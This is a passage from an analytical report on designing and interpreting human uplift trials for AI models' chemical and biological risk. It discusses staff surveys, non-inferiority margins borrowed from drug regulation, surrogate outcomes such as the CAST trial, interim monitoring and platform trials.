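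### Asking staff how much AI helps

Anthropic used a survey to assess Claude Opus 4 against a different threshold, the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Four researchers on its technical staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, then estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimated boost was below 3 times. None of them thought it could, and Anthropic did not report the median boost.

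The survey is far weaker evidence than a trial, because its only control condition is each person's estimate of how the work would have gone without the model. The sample was also too small for Anthropic's own rule. If half of all its researchers would have answered yes, four chosen at random would all answer no about 6% of the time. Anthropic also used automated research tests, and Opus 4 scored well below the company's cutoffs on most of them.

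People's tendency to overestimate AI's help makes this test more cautious. The developers in METR's first trial believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but their measured speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Inflated estimates reach the threshold of 3 sooner, which makes it harder to rule the threshold out. But the bias may change. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR thinks its staff may have answered more accurately because they knew about the earlier overestimates, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected.

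The answers also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. The median respondent in that survey reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians for the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand, but that the researcher might not have built at all without AI. The typical respondent would reach Anthropic's mark of 3 if it measured speed, but would fall well short if it measured value. METR recommends asking about value, and suspects that Anthropic's staff may have been thinking about speed.

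Anthropic's survey samples grew from fewer than 20 people for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to 130 for Mythos Preview. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most respondents share. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded. Seven respondents put the increase in value at 10 times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

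Surveys are cheap and can cover far more kinds of work than a trial. METR suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools. A company could also randomise AI access for a sample of tasks and compare the measured gain with what staff report, to learn how far to trust later surveys. METR's own first trial is the only study it knows of that collected both measurements and self-reports from the same people.

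### Tasks and participants

Researchers can test only a few of the ways someone might cause harm, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between studying a whole process and studying one step in depth. A trial of a whole process is closer to the real threat, but if most participants fail early, it gives little information about the later steps. Laboratory trials also restrict participants' choice of methods, because researchers cannot supply equipment for every approach.

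The written and laboratory trials differed in participants, models, time limits and scoring as well as in task, so the gap between their results may not be due to manual skill alone. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers could have the same randomised participants write a plan and then carry it out. This would not show how well either result predicts real danger.

#### Skill with AI

An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI might show little uplift, but the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee thought that researchers often confuse how much a model helps people now with how much it would help after they had several years to learn. The second is closer to what a developer needs to know before release, and measuring it requires trained participants.

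Most of the researchers McCaslin and colleagues consulted favoured training participants to use AI, or recruiting people already familiar with it, in studies that measure the most a model can do. Both groups should receive the training, as they did in the laboratory trial, because training only the AI group might also teach it some biology that the control group doesn't learn.

Measuring people's abilities before the trial can also make the estimate more precise. In the laboratory trial, nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the control group, with an odds ratio of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). The ratio was 1.84 (0.94 to 3.62) in the AI group. The two ratios are nearly the same, and a direct test found no sign of a difference (p = 0.90), so the fact that only the first is statistically significant is not evidence that AI makes reasoning ability less important.

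The guidelines recommend measuring expertise and skill with AI beforehand and balancing both across the groups. If an earlier measurement correlates with the final score at r, adjusting for it reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction of about r², or a quarter when r is 0.5. For a trial with ten people per group, this is probably the least expensive improvement available.

#### Motivation and pay

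Real attackers may be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants a suitable hourly rate with bonuses for reaching milestones. But a bonus gives the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues argued that most of their participants had little reason to cheat because they received no bonus, but the lack of a bonus also gave them less reason to persist with a difficult question. Paying a bonus and blocking access to AI, as the laboratory trial did, is better for studying determined people but requires much more supervision.

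#### Stand-ins for attackers

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, and even legitimate specialists may cost too much. One interviewee studied law students instead of practising lawyers, whose time was too expensive. Companies sometimes use their own employees, who may have more technical skill than many attackers and may know each other well enough to share answers. People with security clearances may know more about the subject than most attackers do.

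The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict, because a skilled participant may need AI less or may get more out of it. Anthropic's two trials of Claude Sonnet 3.7 are slightly reassuring, since Anthropic employees and outside participants both had an uplift ratio of about 2.1. But these estimates were imprecise, and neither group was selected for persistence or willingness to cause harm.

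### Models that change or refuse

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model can change during a study, because its developer can update it without telling the researchers. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same point in the study, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants start at different times, some will do the same work with a better model than others use.

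Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of the model. This is easy for a company testing its own model but difficult for outsiders. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was added partway through. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues both gave participants models from several companies. This is realistic, since an attacker can check one model's answer against another's, but even a very large trial of this kind cannot show whether a particular model has crossed its developer's threshold.

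Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off, while Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards in place. A trial without safeguards is more relevant to judging which protections a model needs or what would happen if someone stole it. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on Long-Form Virology, they scored refusals as zero, so a low score could mean either that a model could not answer or that it refused to.

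Recommendations also differ on the software around the model. The guidelines call for identical interfaces in both groups, with the AI features disabled for the controls, so that a better layout does not look like a benefit of AI. McCaslin and colleagues want the AI tools to be easy and pleasant to use, because people otherwise use them too little. Identical interfaces isolate the model's contribution, but the effect of the whole product is more useful for a safeguard decision, because an attacker would have the interface too.

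### Reporting standards

Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 researchers and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. They identified nine challenges:

- choosing realistic measures
- defining the control condition
- recruiting the right people
- differences in skill with AI
- keeping the model the same
- preventing contamination between groups
- participants' expectations of AI
- documenting the study
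- interpreting results as models and users change.

They considered only one of the problems, changes to the model, to be specific to language models. The others have precedents in older trials, though the usual remedies are inadequate for some of them.

Small samples are not on the list because, as Paskov and colleagues explain, the interviewees' concerns were about defining, identifying and generalising effects, not statistical estimation. These concerns may partly reflect who was interviewed. The median study had 110 participants, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews are probably of little use for judging company trials with ten people per group. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee said that model cards, the reports companies publish with their models, often don't make clear whether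 participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a test or a planning exercise.

Under the 33 guidelines of May 2026, researchers should also name one primary outcome and the smallest effect of practical importance in advance, report how consistently graders agreed, and account for everyone who dropped out. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power at their strict significance level takes about 170 to 300 people per group, more than any trial in the comparison table had.

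The guidelines also include a template for stating a result, which readers can use to check quickly whether a published trial reports the necessary details. For the laboratory trial, the completed template would read, "Among novices, assignment to mid-2025 AI models changed completion of the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9) over eight weeks, compared with access to the internet without AI." Readers outside Anthropic could not complete the template for the Opus 4 trial, because the company did not report random assignment or a labelled interval.

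The framework has not had a systematic review or a pilot, and nobody has tested whether following it improves research. Its developers want expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses it to inform governance decisions. Its guideline on sharing data and study materials would need changes for weapons research, where the materials may be dangerous.

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, depending on how much it discloses. The score measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or the safety of the model.

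STREAM offers only preliminary advice on human uplift studies, in an appendix. The advice is for researchers to explain how they chose the task and participants, what the sample is large enough to show, how they dealt with cheating, what AI training participants received, and which safeguards were active. This advice is not scored, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard does not cover everything an uplift study may need to report. For the rest, they refer researchers to clinical trial standards such as CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials.

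STREAM offers a workable solution for details that are too sensitive to publish. A company can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Anthropic could do this with its rubric for weapons plans.

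## Showing that an effect is small: lessons from non-inferiority trials

Most uplift trials test whether AI helps. A developer that wants to release a model without stronger safeguards needs evidence for a different claim, that any help is too small to matter. A non-significant result does not provide it, because a small trial can miss a real difference. Drug researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new medicine is not much worse than an old one, and they usually solve it with a non-inferiority trial.

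### How the test works in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that researchers need a non-inferiority trial when an existing drug saves lives, because giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. Researchers instead compare the new drug with the existing one, and they have to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin they set before the trial.

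An ordinary trial starts from the hypothesis that the treatments do not differ. A non-inferiority trial starts from the hypothesis that the new drug is unacceptably worse, and the data have to reject it. If T is the death rate with the new drug, C is the death rate with the existing one, and M is the margin, the hypotheses are

starting hypothesis: T − C ≥ M

alternative: T − C < M

Researchers accept the alternative only if the upper end of the confidence interval for T − C, not just the estimate, is below M.

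The INJECT trial used this method to compare reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, with an older drug, streptokinase. Earlier placebo trials had shown that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 2.1. FDA used the cautious figure of 2.1 and required reteplase to keep at least half of that benefit, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. The confidence interval from INJECT excluded an increase in the death rate that large, and FDA approved reteplase.

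The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, covers the same method in E9, a statistics guideline that FDA also publishes. E9 says that researchers should specify the margin in the trial's protocol and justify it clinically. It also says that concluding two treatments are equivalent because a test found no significant difference is inappropriate. Some readers drew that kind of conclusion from the early trials of GPT-4 and RAND's chatbots.

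### The same test for uplift

An uplift trial is simpler than INJECT in one respect, because it has a control group without the model and so measures the model's effect directly. INJECT had no placebo group, so its conclusion depended on old trials of streptokinase. The closest medical equivalent to an uplift trial is a trial that checks whether a drug causes a side effect. FDA's 2016 guidance does not cover safety trials, but the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does. The draft describes the aim of such trials as showing that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in risk.

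For uplift, the starting hypothesis is that the AI group's success rate exceeds the control group's by at least the margin. A developer can claim that the uplift is acceptable only if the upper end of the confidence interval for this difference is below a margin it fixed in advance. The table shows how to read five possible results when the margin is 10 percentage points.

| 95% interval for the gain (points) | Does AI help? | Is the gain below 10 points? |
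|---|---|---|
| −4 to 6 | Not shown | Yes |
| 1 to 7 | Yes | Yes |
| −5 to 17 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 4 to 20 | Yes | Not shown |
| 12 to 25 | Yes | No |

In the second row, the model's uplift is statistically significant but acceptably small. In the third, the difference is not significant on an ordinary test, but the trial does not support a claim of safety.

Reversing the hypotheses also changes which error the significance level limits. In an ordinary trial, a 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a real effect. In the reversed test, it limits the chance of passing a model whose true uplift is at or above the margin. A small trial with low power is then more likely to fail a harmless model, so a developer gains nothing by running one. This suits a field in which many researchers consider missing a danger worse than raising a false alarm.

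Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a related method, the equivalence test, for uplift trials that find no significant difference. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to reject the hypothesis that the AI group did better by at least the margin and one to reject the hypothesis that it did worse by at least the margin. Only the first test matters for safety, because a model that hinders attackers is not dangerous. Requiring both to reject raises the sample needed for a 10-point margin from 106 to 133 people per group, under the assumptions in the next table.

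The intervals from the 2025 laboratory trial would have met a margin of 10 points but not 5, and would have excluded a fivefold ratio but not a doubling. However, the researchers had not set a margin, and the FDA does not accept a non-inferiority claim if researchers chose the margin after seeing the results of a trial that failed to show superiority. Readers who chose a margin before seeing the results can still compare it with the published interval.

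### How many people it takes

Suppose that the true success rate, p, is 6.6% in both groups, the rate among controls in the laboratory trial. The number of people needed in each group to exclude a gain of M is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, a margin of 10 points requires

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / 0.10² ≈ 106

To exclude a risk ratio of R, the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio:

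n = (z_α + z_β)² × [2(1 − p) / p] / (ln R)²

The last column of the table shows the chance that a trial with 76 people per group, about the size of the laboratory trial, would exclude each effect if AI truly made no difference.

| Effect to exclude | People needed per group | Chance with 76 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 15 points | 47 | 98% |
| Gain of 10 points | 106 | 80% |
| Gain of 5 points | 422 | 34% |
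| Fivefold ratio | 94 | 84% |
| Ratio of 2.8 | 229 | 52% |
| Doubling | 505 | 31% |

Anthropic considered the ratio of 2.8 acceptable for Claude Opus 4, although it applied the ratio to average scores on written plans. A trial with ten people per group is far too small to exclude any of these effects on a task this hard.

These figures are slightly optimistic because successes are rare. The table also uses the one-sided 5% level from INJECT. The FDA more often uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is equivalent to a one-sided 2.5% test and requires about 23% more people.

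The assumption that AI makes no difference matters more. If the model truly adds 2 points, a trial designed to exclude a gain of 5 has to detect a difference of only 3 points, so it would need about 1,330 people per group instead of 422. A developer that expects a little uplift therefore has to choose between a wide margin and a very large trial.

Ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes 505 people per group, twice as many as ruling out a gain of 6.6 percentage points, even though the two are the same when the control rate is exactly 6.6%. A doubling is harder to rule out because the ratio is more sensitive to uncertainty in the control rate. The required number grows quickly on harder tasks, reaching about 3,500 people per group if only 1% of people succeed unaided.

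### Why a careless trial looks safe

Many problems in running a trial make the two groups' results more alike, such as AI users giving up on the model, controls secretly using a chatbot, and people in both groups dropping out. In an ordinary trial, these problems make it harder to find an effect, so researchers who find one anyway can be fairly confident in it. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers are trying to show that one group does not do much worse than the other, so the same problems make it easier to reach that conclusion.

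Suppose a model raises the success rate from 6.6% to 18.6%, a gain of 12 points, and the margin is 10. A well-run trial with 422 people per group would wrongly pass this model less than 1% of the time. Now suppose that 20% of the AI group never use the model and 10% of the control group secretly do. The expected difference between the groups becomes

12 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 8.4 points

The diluted difference is below the margin, and the model wrongly passes about 18% of the time. Recruiting more people makes this mistake more likely, because a larger trial measures the diluted difference more precisely. With 2,000 people per group, the model passes about 47% of the time.

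The FDA warns that analysing everyone in their assigned group, the usual safeguard against bias, is not necessarily the cautious choice in a non-inferiority trial. People who never used the treatment still count as treated, which can make the groups look more similar. E9 adds that people who drop out tend to show no benefit in either group, which has the same effect. But excluding these people can also introduce bias, and the EMA advises against doing so by default.

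One remedy FDA mentions for missing results is to fill them in as though the null hypothesis were true, which here means assuming that AI raises the success rate by the full margin. Suppose the margin is 10 points, each group has 100 people, 20 leave each group, and five of the remaining 80 succeed in each. Counting the people who left as failures gives a difference of zero between the groups. Assuming instead that those who left the AI group would have succeeded 10 points more often than those who left the control group gives a difference of 2 points. The claim of safety is more convincing if the confidence interval stays below the margin even under the second assumption.

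Incentives make the problem worse. E10, an ICH guideline on control groups that the FDA also publishes, observes that researchers have a strong reason to run a trial well when they are trying to show a difference, and can have a much weaker one when they hope to find none. They still have a reason to reduce random error, because it widens the confidence interval and makes it harder to rule out a large effect. A company that hopes to show its own model gives little uplift would therefore benefit from consistent grading, but not from teaching participants to use the model well or from keeping chatbots away from the control group. Outside reviewers should look most closely at the training and at the control group's access to chatbots.

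### Showing that the trial could have detected help

Even a carefully run trial can find no difference because the task was too hard, the time too short or the scoring too coarse for the effect of any assistance to show. Drug researchers say that such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Under E10, researchers who want to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include another treatment that does, to confirm that the trial can detect it.

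In an uplift trial, this could be a third group of novices with the internet and a human expert as a coach. If the coached novices succeed far more often than the controls, the trial was able to detect a benefit from help. If they do no better than the controls, finding the same for the AI group is weak evidence that the model is safe. The laboratory trial had no such group, so nobody knows how much eight weeks of coaching would have raised the completion rate.

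The third group can be small if coaching works well. If coaching raises the success rate from 6.6% to 40%, about 20 coached people and 106 controls would be enough to detect the difference with 90% power, though an exact test would need somewhat more coached people. If it raises the rate only to 20%, the third group would need about 106 people, as many as each of the other groups.

The coach should not be too helpful. Detecting a gain of 33 points does not show that a trial could detect one of 10, and FDA defines assay sensitivity in terms of a difference of a specified size. A coach who stands at the bench and corrects a novice's hand movements also gives help that a chatbot cannot. A fairer comparison would be an expert who only answers typed questions and looks at photographs. This would also help explain the result, because if novices did no better with an expert's written advice, better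 written advice from a newer model would probably not help them much either.

Very easy tasks cause the opposite problem. E10 notes that a trial cannot show a benefit if most participants would improve anyway. On the laboratory trial's pipetting task, for example, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29, so a developer with a margin of 1.5 could not have failed.

E10 sometimes allows researchers to rely on past trials of the same design instead of adding a group, but biology has had too few uplift trials for that. A trial that does find a difference, such as the study in which novices answered biology questions, needs neither past trials nor an extra group, because the difference shows that the trial could detect one.

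### Where a margin could come from

A developer could derive a margin from a threat model, an explicit account of who might attempt an attack and what would stop them. In its simplest form:

margin = acceptable extra attacks per year / (attempts per year × chance that someone who completes the trial's task would succeed in a real attack)

Suppose ten people a year would attempt an attack, and a developer decides that its model should add at most one successful attack per thousand years, or 0.001 a year. If one in 500 people who can complete the task would also overcome every other obstacle, the margin is

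0.001 / (10 × 0.002) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

If the figure is one in 1,000, the margin is 10 points and the trial needs about 106 people per group. If it is one in 100, the margin is 1 point and the trial needs more than 10,000 per group. Nobody knows this figure to within a factor of ten. The formula assumes the model helps only with the task in the trial. If the model helps with other stages too, the margin should be smaller.

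A developer could deal with such uncertainty by using a cautious value for each input. FDA did something similar with streptokinase, basing its margin on the lower end of the interval for the old drug's benefit rather than on the best estimate. FDA also advises against automatic reductions, such as halving a figure to be safe, and prefers specific adjustments based on data. So a developer that makes its margin stricter should say which assumption it doubts.

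The developer also has to choose whether to express the margin as a difference or a ratio. After reteplase, FDA switched to ratios for drugs of this kind because death rates among untreated patients were falling, and the proportion of deaths prevented seemed more stable than the number. The next drug, tenecteplase, had to show that its death rate was less than 1.14 times that of an existing drug. FDA approved tenecteplase after its trial, ASSENT II, found an upper confidence limit of 1.104. Similar reasoning may favour ratios for uplift, but FDA had several placebo trials to support its choice, and uplift researchers have no comparable evidence.

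Any margin chosen for an uplift study can be criticized as arbitrary, but drug margins are partly arbitrary too. FDA acknowledges that regulators often settle for preserving half of a drug's benefit at least partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials. EMA's draft is stricter and says that if a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a meaningful difference, researchers should admit this instead of picking "an arbitrary achievable margin".

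EMA's position is better for AI companies because they choose their own margins and run their own trials. The objection also applies to thresholds without numbers. A company that asks whether a model "significantly" helps people still has to choose a cutoff, and if it does so after the trial, the result can influence the choice. A published margin lets outsiders dispute the assumptions behind it and check whether the company applies it to every model.

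A numerical threshold can still be badly chosen. Anthropic's worrying ratio of 5, for example, was probably unattainable. A margin also doesn't have to be a strict cutoff. The FDA may accept a drug that narrowly misses the margin for how much of the existing treatment's benefit it must preserve, if the trial clearly shows that the drug works. It is much less flexible about the evidence that the drug works at all.

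### Offering AI and using it well

Before choosing a margin, researchers have to decide which effect it applies to. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1), introduced a framework for this decision based on the estimand, a precise description of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. An estimand specifies the population, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference or a ratio), and how to treat events after assignment, such as a patient stopping the drug or taking another one.

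Researchers can handle such events in several ways. A treatment policy strategy counts the outcome whether or not the event occurred, so it estimates the effect of prescribing the drug. A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the event, for example if everyone had kept taking the drug. In comments on a draft of the addendum, the drug industry federation EFPIA said the treatment policy strategy seems unsuitable for non-inferiority trials, because data from people who have stopped treatment are likely to make the two groups look alike. EMA's draft does not rule the strategy out in general, but warns that it can hide important differences.

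In an uplift trial, the first strategy estimates the effect of offering people a model, including those who ignore it or ask it poor questions. That effect is relevant to what would happen soon after a public release. The second strategy can estimate the effect of using the model well, which is more relevant to a determined attacker with months to learn.

The two effects can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that offering a model raises success by 4 points, but only half of the AI group use it properly and the others gain nothing. The effect of proper use is then 8 points. A large enough trial could show that the effect of the offer is below a 5-point margin, even though the effect of proper use is above it. To exclude a 5-point effect of proper use, the trial would have to exclude a 2.5-point effect of the offer, which takes about 1,690 people per group instead of 422.

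*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating the effect of assignment as the main result and the effect of actual use as a check. This makes sense for a claim that AI helps, but a developer who claims that it does not help much should have to show that both effects are below the margin.

Whether participants used a model is easier to measure than whether they used it well, and comparing only the skilful users with the whole control group would undo the randomisation. Training everyone to a fixed standard in using AI before random assignment is safer. The effect of offering the model would then be close to the effect of using it well, and the trial would need far fewer people than one that corrects for poor use afterwards. Before assignment, researchers should exclude volunteers who don't reach the standard. They should also report how many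 they excluded, since the result would apply only to people who can learn to use the model.

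## Proxy outcomes, interim looks and trials that add new models

A developer who runs a non-inferiority trial perfectly still learns only about the proxy task. Doctors face a similar problem when the outcome that matters, such as death, takes years to observe. They often measure a surrogate instead, an outcome that appears sooner and that they expect to change along with the one that matters. The proxy task is the surrogate in an uplift trial, and a heart trial in the late 1980s showed that a plausible surrogate can be badly misleading.

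### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, which doctors knew were associated with a death rate about four times as high. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively. As DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors widely believed that the drugs would therefore save lives, and prescribed them although no trial had shown that they did.

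That trial, known as CAST, tested the belief. Before assigning patients to groups, the researchers tried the drugs on each of them and kept only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, so the drugs had already improved the surrogate in everyone who entered the comparison. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk ratio was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and there was about one additional death for every 22 people treated.

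The extra beats predicted death, but removing them did not prevent it. An uplift trial could go wrong in the same way. Skilled biologists probably write better plans and also do better laboratory work, so plan scores and laboratory success would be correlated even if raising someone's plan score did not improve their laboratory work.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions for a valid surrogate. For a trial that uses plan scores to stand in for success in a real attack, they are:

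1. Access to AI changes the plan score.
2. Access to AI changes the chance of real success.
3. People with higher plan scores succeed more often.
4. Among people with the same plan score, those with AI and those without it are equally likely to succeed.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. It says that AI affects success only through the score:

P(success | score, AI access) = P(success | score)

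Extra heartbeats met the third condition. If they had also met the fourth, the death rate should have been lower among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo.

Plan scores could fail the fourth condition in either direction. A score may understate how well someone will carry out the plan if they can still ask the model for help when something goes wrong, or overstate it if they copied the plan from the model and don't understand it well enough to adapt it. Question sets leave out even more of the work. AI helped novices far more on biology questions than in the 2025 laboratory trial, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

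Single laboratory steps are closer to the real work, but they can also mislead. In the laboratory trial, about 22 AI users and 18 controls reached the easier milestone for the cloning task, so measuring only the milestone would have shown a slight advantage for AI. If everyone who completed the task had passed the milestone, 12 of those 22 AI users finished, compared with 14 of the 18 controls. The fourth condition requires these completion rates to be the same. Chance could explain this gap in such small groups (p = 0.19 by Fisher's exact test), so the data neither confirm nor rule out the milestone as a surrogate.

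### Measuring how alike two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues would trust a proxy only if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar safe tasks (an R² above 0.25). They describe each task with 18 numbers, which cover its cognitive demands, the fields of knowledge it draws on, the resources it needs and the kind of risk it carries. They then calculate how similar two tasks are from these numbers.

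An appendix to the same paper sets a different, weaker test. Researchers measure uplift on both tasks in many pairs, and the two uplifts need a correlation of 0.25. For a simple straight-line prediction, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variation. An R² of 0.25 requires a correlation of 0.5.

I think the appendix measures the right quantity but sets too low a standard. The surrogate in CAST, irregular heartbeats, predicted who would die. It failed as a surrogate because the drugs' effect on irregular heartbeats did not predict their effect on deaths. A proxy for uplift likewise has to predict uplift, not just performance.

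Checking this would take many trials. With 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, researchers would need about 29 pairs of tasks to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero, and about 123 pairs for a correlation of 0.25. They would need more pairs if the trials were small, because random error in the uplift estimates pulls the observed correlation towards zero. If chance accounts for half the variation in both sets of estimates, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.25.

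The similarity score also needs work. In the paper's example, a harmless protein-making task has a similarity of 0.78 to planning how to acquire dangerous materials, which gives an 88% probability that the proxy would pass. But the same illustrative settings give a 68% probability to a pair of tasks with a similarity of zero. The score also depends on the scale of the weights given to the 18 numbers, since doubling every weight halves it. A single score can also hide important differences, as in the example, where the two tasks are close on cognitive demands and knowledge but far apart on all four risk numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point and say that experiments and domain experts should settle the dimensions and weights.

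Even a perfected scheme would only link safe tasks to each other. Researchers make a task safe by removing whatever makes the original dangerous, and this may change how much AI helps. A developer has to rely on expert argument to link the hardest safe task to the dangerous one.

### Looking at the results early

CAST's researchers planned to enrol 4,400 patients but stopped testing the two drugs after only 15% of the expected deaths from arrhythmia. Early looks at the data can save lives, but they also create false alarms, because each look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of course slides from the University of Washington, gives the probability of at least one false alarm when researchers test at the 5% level at equally spaced looks:

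| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

Five independent tests would give about 23%. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the ones before it.

The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence at the early looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a boundary for z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. With five looks and an overall two-sided level of 5%, the boundary at look number i is

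z = 4.562 / √i

The table applies this to an imagined uplift trial with five batches of 80 novices, half of whom have access to AI. The last column shows the largest gain from AI that could not be ruled out, using the same boundary, if 6.6% of each group succeeded.

| Look | People per group so far | z needed | Two-sided p needed | Largest gain still possible (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 25 |
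| 2 | 80 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 13 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 6 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 5 |

The final test is only slightly stricter than an ordinary one, which requires a z of 1.96, so the early looks reduce power very little. If AI raised success from 6.6% to 21.6%, the trial would have roughly a one in three chance of stopping by the second look and a better than three in four chance of stopping by the third. But early stopping exaggerates effects. With 6.6% of controls succeeding, AI users would have to be about 18 points ahead to cross the boundary at the second look, so a trial that stopped there would overstate the true gain of 15 points.

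#### Who sees the early results

In drug trials, an independent monitoring board, usually three to nine outside experts, reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the sponsor. CAST's investigators had planned a one-sided test for benefit only. The board added a boundary for harm before it saw any data. In September 1988 it saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, under coded labels, and decided to wait. Those figures would have crossed the boundary, but they were incomplete because some clinic reports were late. The full count of 10 against 22 would not have crossed it. The board recommended stopping both drugs the following April, when the evidence was much stronger and the researchers had checked it.

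Participants in an uplift trial face no comparable danger from the model, but the public is at risk if the developer has already released it. An early look would therefore serve mainly as a warning. The board could tell the developer only that the trial should continue or that the uplift has crossed the boundary. Company staff who knew the running totals might change how they trained participants or when they released the model. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft ICH guideline, recommends withholding results by group from sponsors, investigators and participants, even when participants know which treatment they are getting.

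#### A stopping rule for uplift

Different kinds of early conclusion need different rules. For a warning that AI helps, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary is probably too strict at the start. If three of the first 40 controls succeeded, about 20 of the 40 AI users would have to succeed to cross it. Pocock's method uses the same boundary of 2.41 at all five looks, so about 12 successes would be enough. However, it makes the final test stricter, which reduces power, and SISCER notes that Pocock himself advised against it. It may still suit a field where missing a danger is a greater concern than raising a false alarm.

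The board should conclude that AI helps too little to matter only when the largest gain still consistent with the data falls below the margin. With a margin of 10 points, this could happen at the third look at the earliest, if the groups do equally well. Drug trials often stop for futility, when the treatment is unlikely to show a benefit. An uplift trial should not stop just because the groups look similar, since stopping then would leave the developer with an interval too wide to support a claim of safety.

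A third use of early data is to adjust a trial's size or task without knowing who had AI. Researchers running the 2025 laboratory trial expected about 30% of all participants to complete the core tasks, but 6% did. If they had checked the results of the first 80 people, they would have seen about five completions instead of the expected 24 or so, and could have recruited more people or chosen an easier task. FDA's E20 draft favours blinded adjustments to a trial's size, provided that researchers write down the rule beforehand.

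None of this would have worked in the trial as it was run, because all the participants started together and the results arrived at the end. Working in batches solves that problem but takes longer. Five eight-week batches would take 40 weeks, unless the laboratory could run several at once.

### Adding new models to a running trial

Drug researchers test streams of new treatments in platform trials, in which treatments join and leave while a shared control group continues. The British RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, compared several Covid-19 treatments with usual care. Within four months it had shown that dexamethasone reduced deaths and that hydroxychloroquine did not, and it went on to test other drugs.

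Testing several models against a shared control group reduces the number of participants needed. If AI makes no difference, excluding a 10-point gain requires 106 people per group. Separate trials of four models therefore need 848 people, while a platform trial that tests all four at once needs 530. This reduction disappears if the models arrive one after another and researchers compare each one only with controls from its own period.

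Adding the earlier controls, as Anthropic seems to have done with some of its groups of biologists, can distort the estimate of uplift if conditions have changed. Suppose the success rate among controls rises from 6.6% to 10% over a year because better explanations appear online, and 12% of people with a new model succeed. The model adds 2 points over current controls but would seem to add 5.4 if compared with the first controls.

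Earlier controls are still worth something if researchers can say how much the success rate tends to drift. If the typical drift between periods is τ, and p is the control group's success rate, then n earlier controls are worth about

1 / [1/n + τ² / p(1 − p)]

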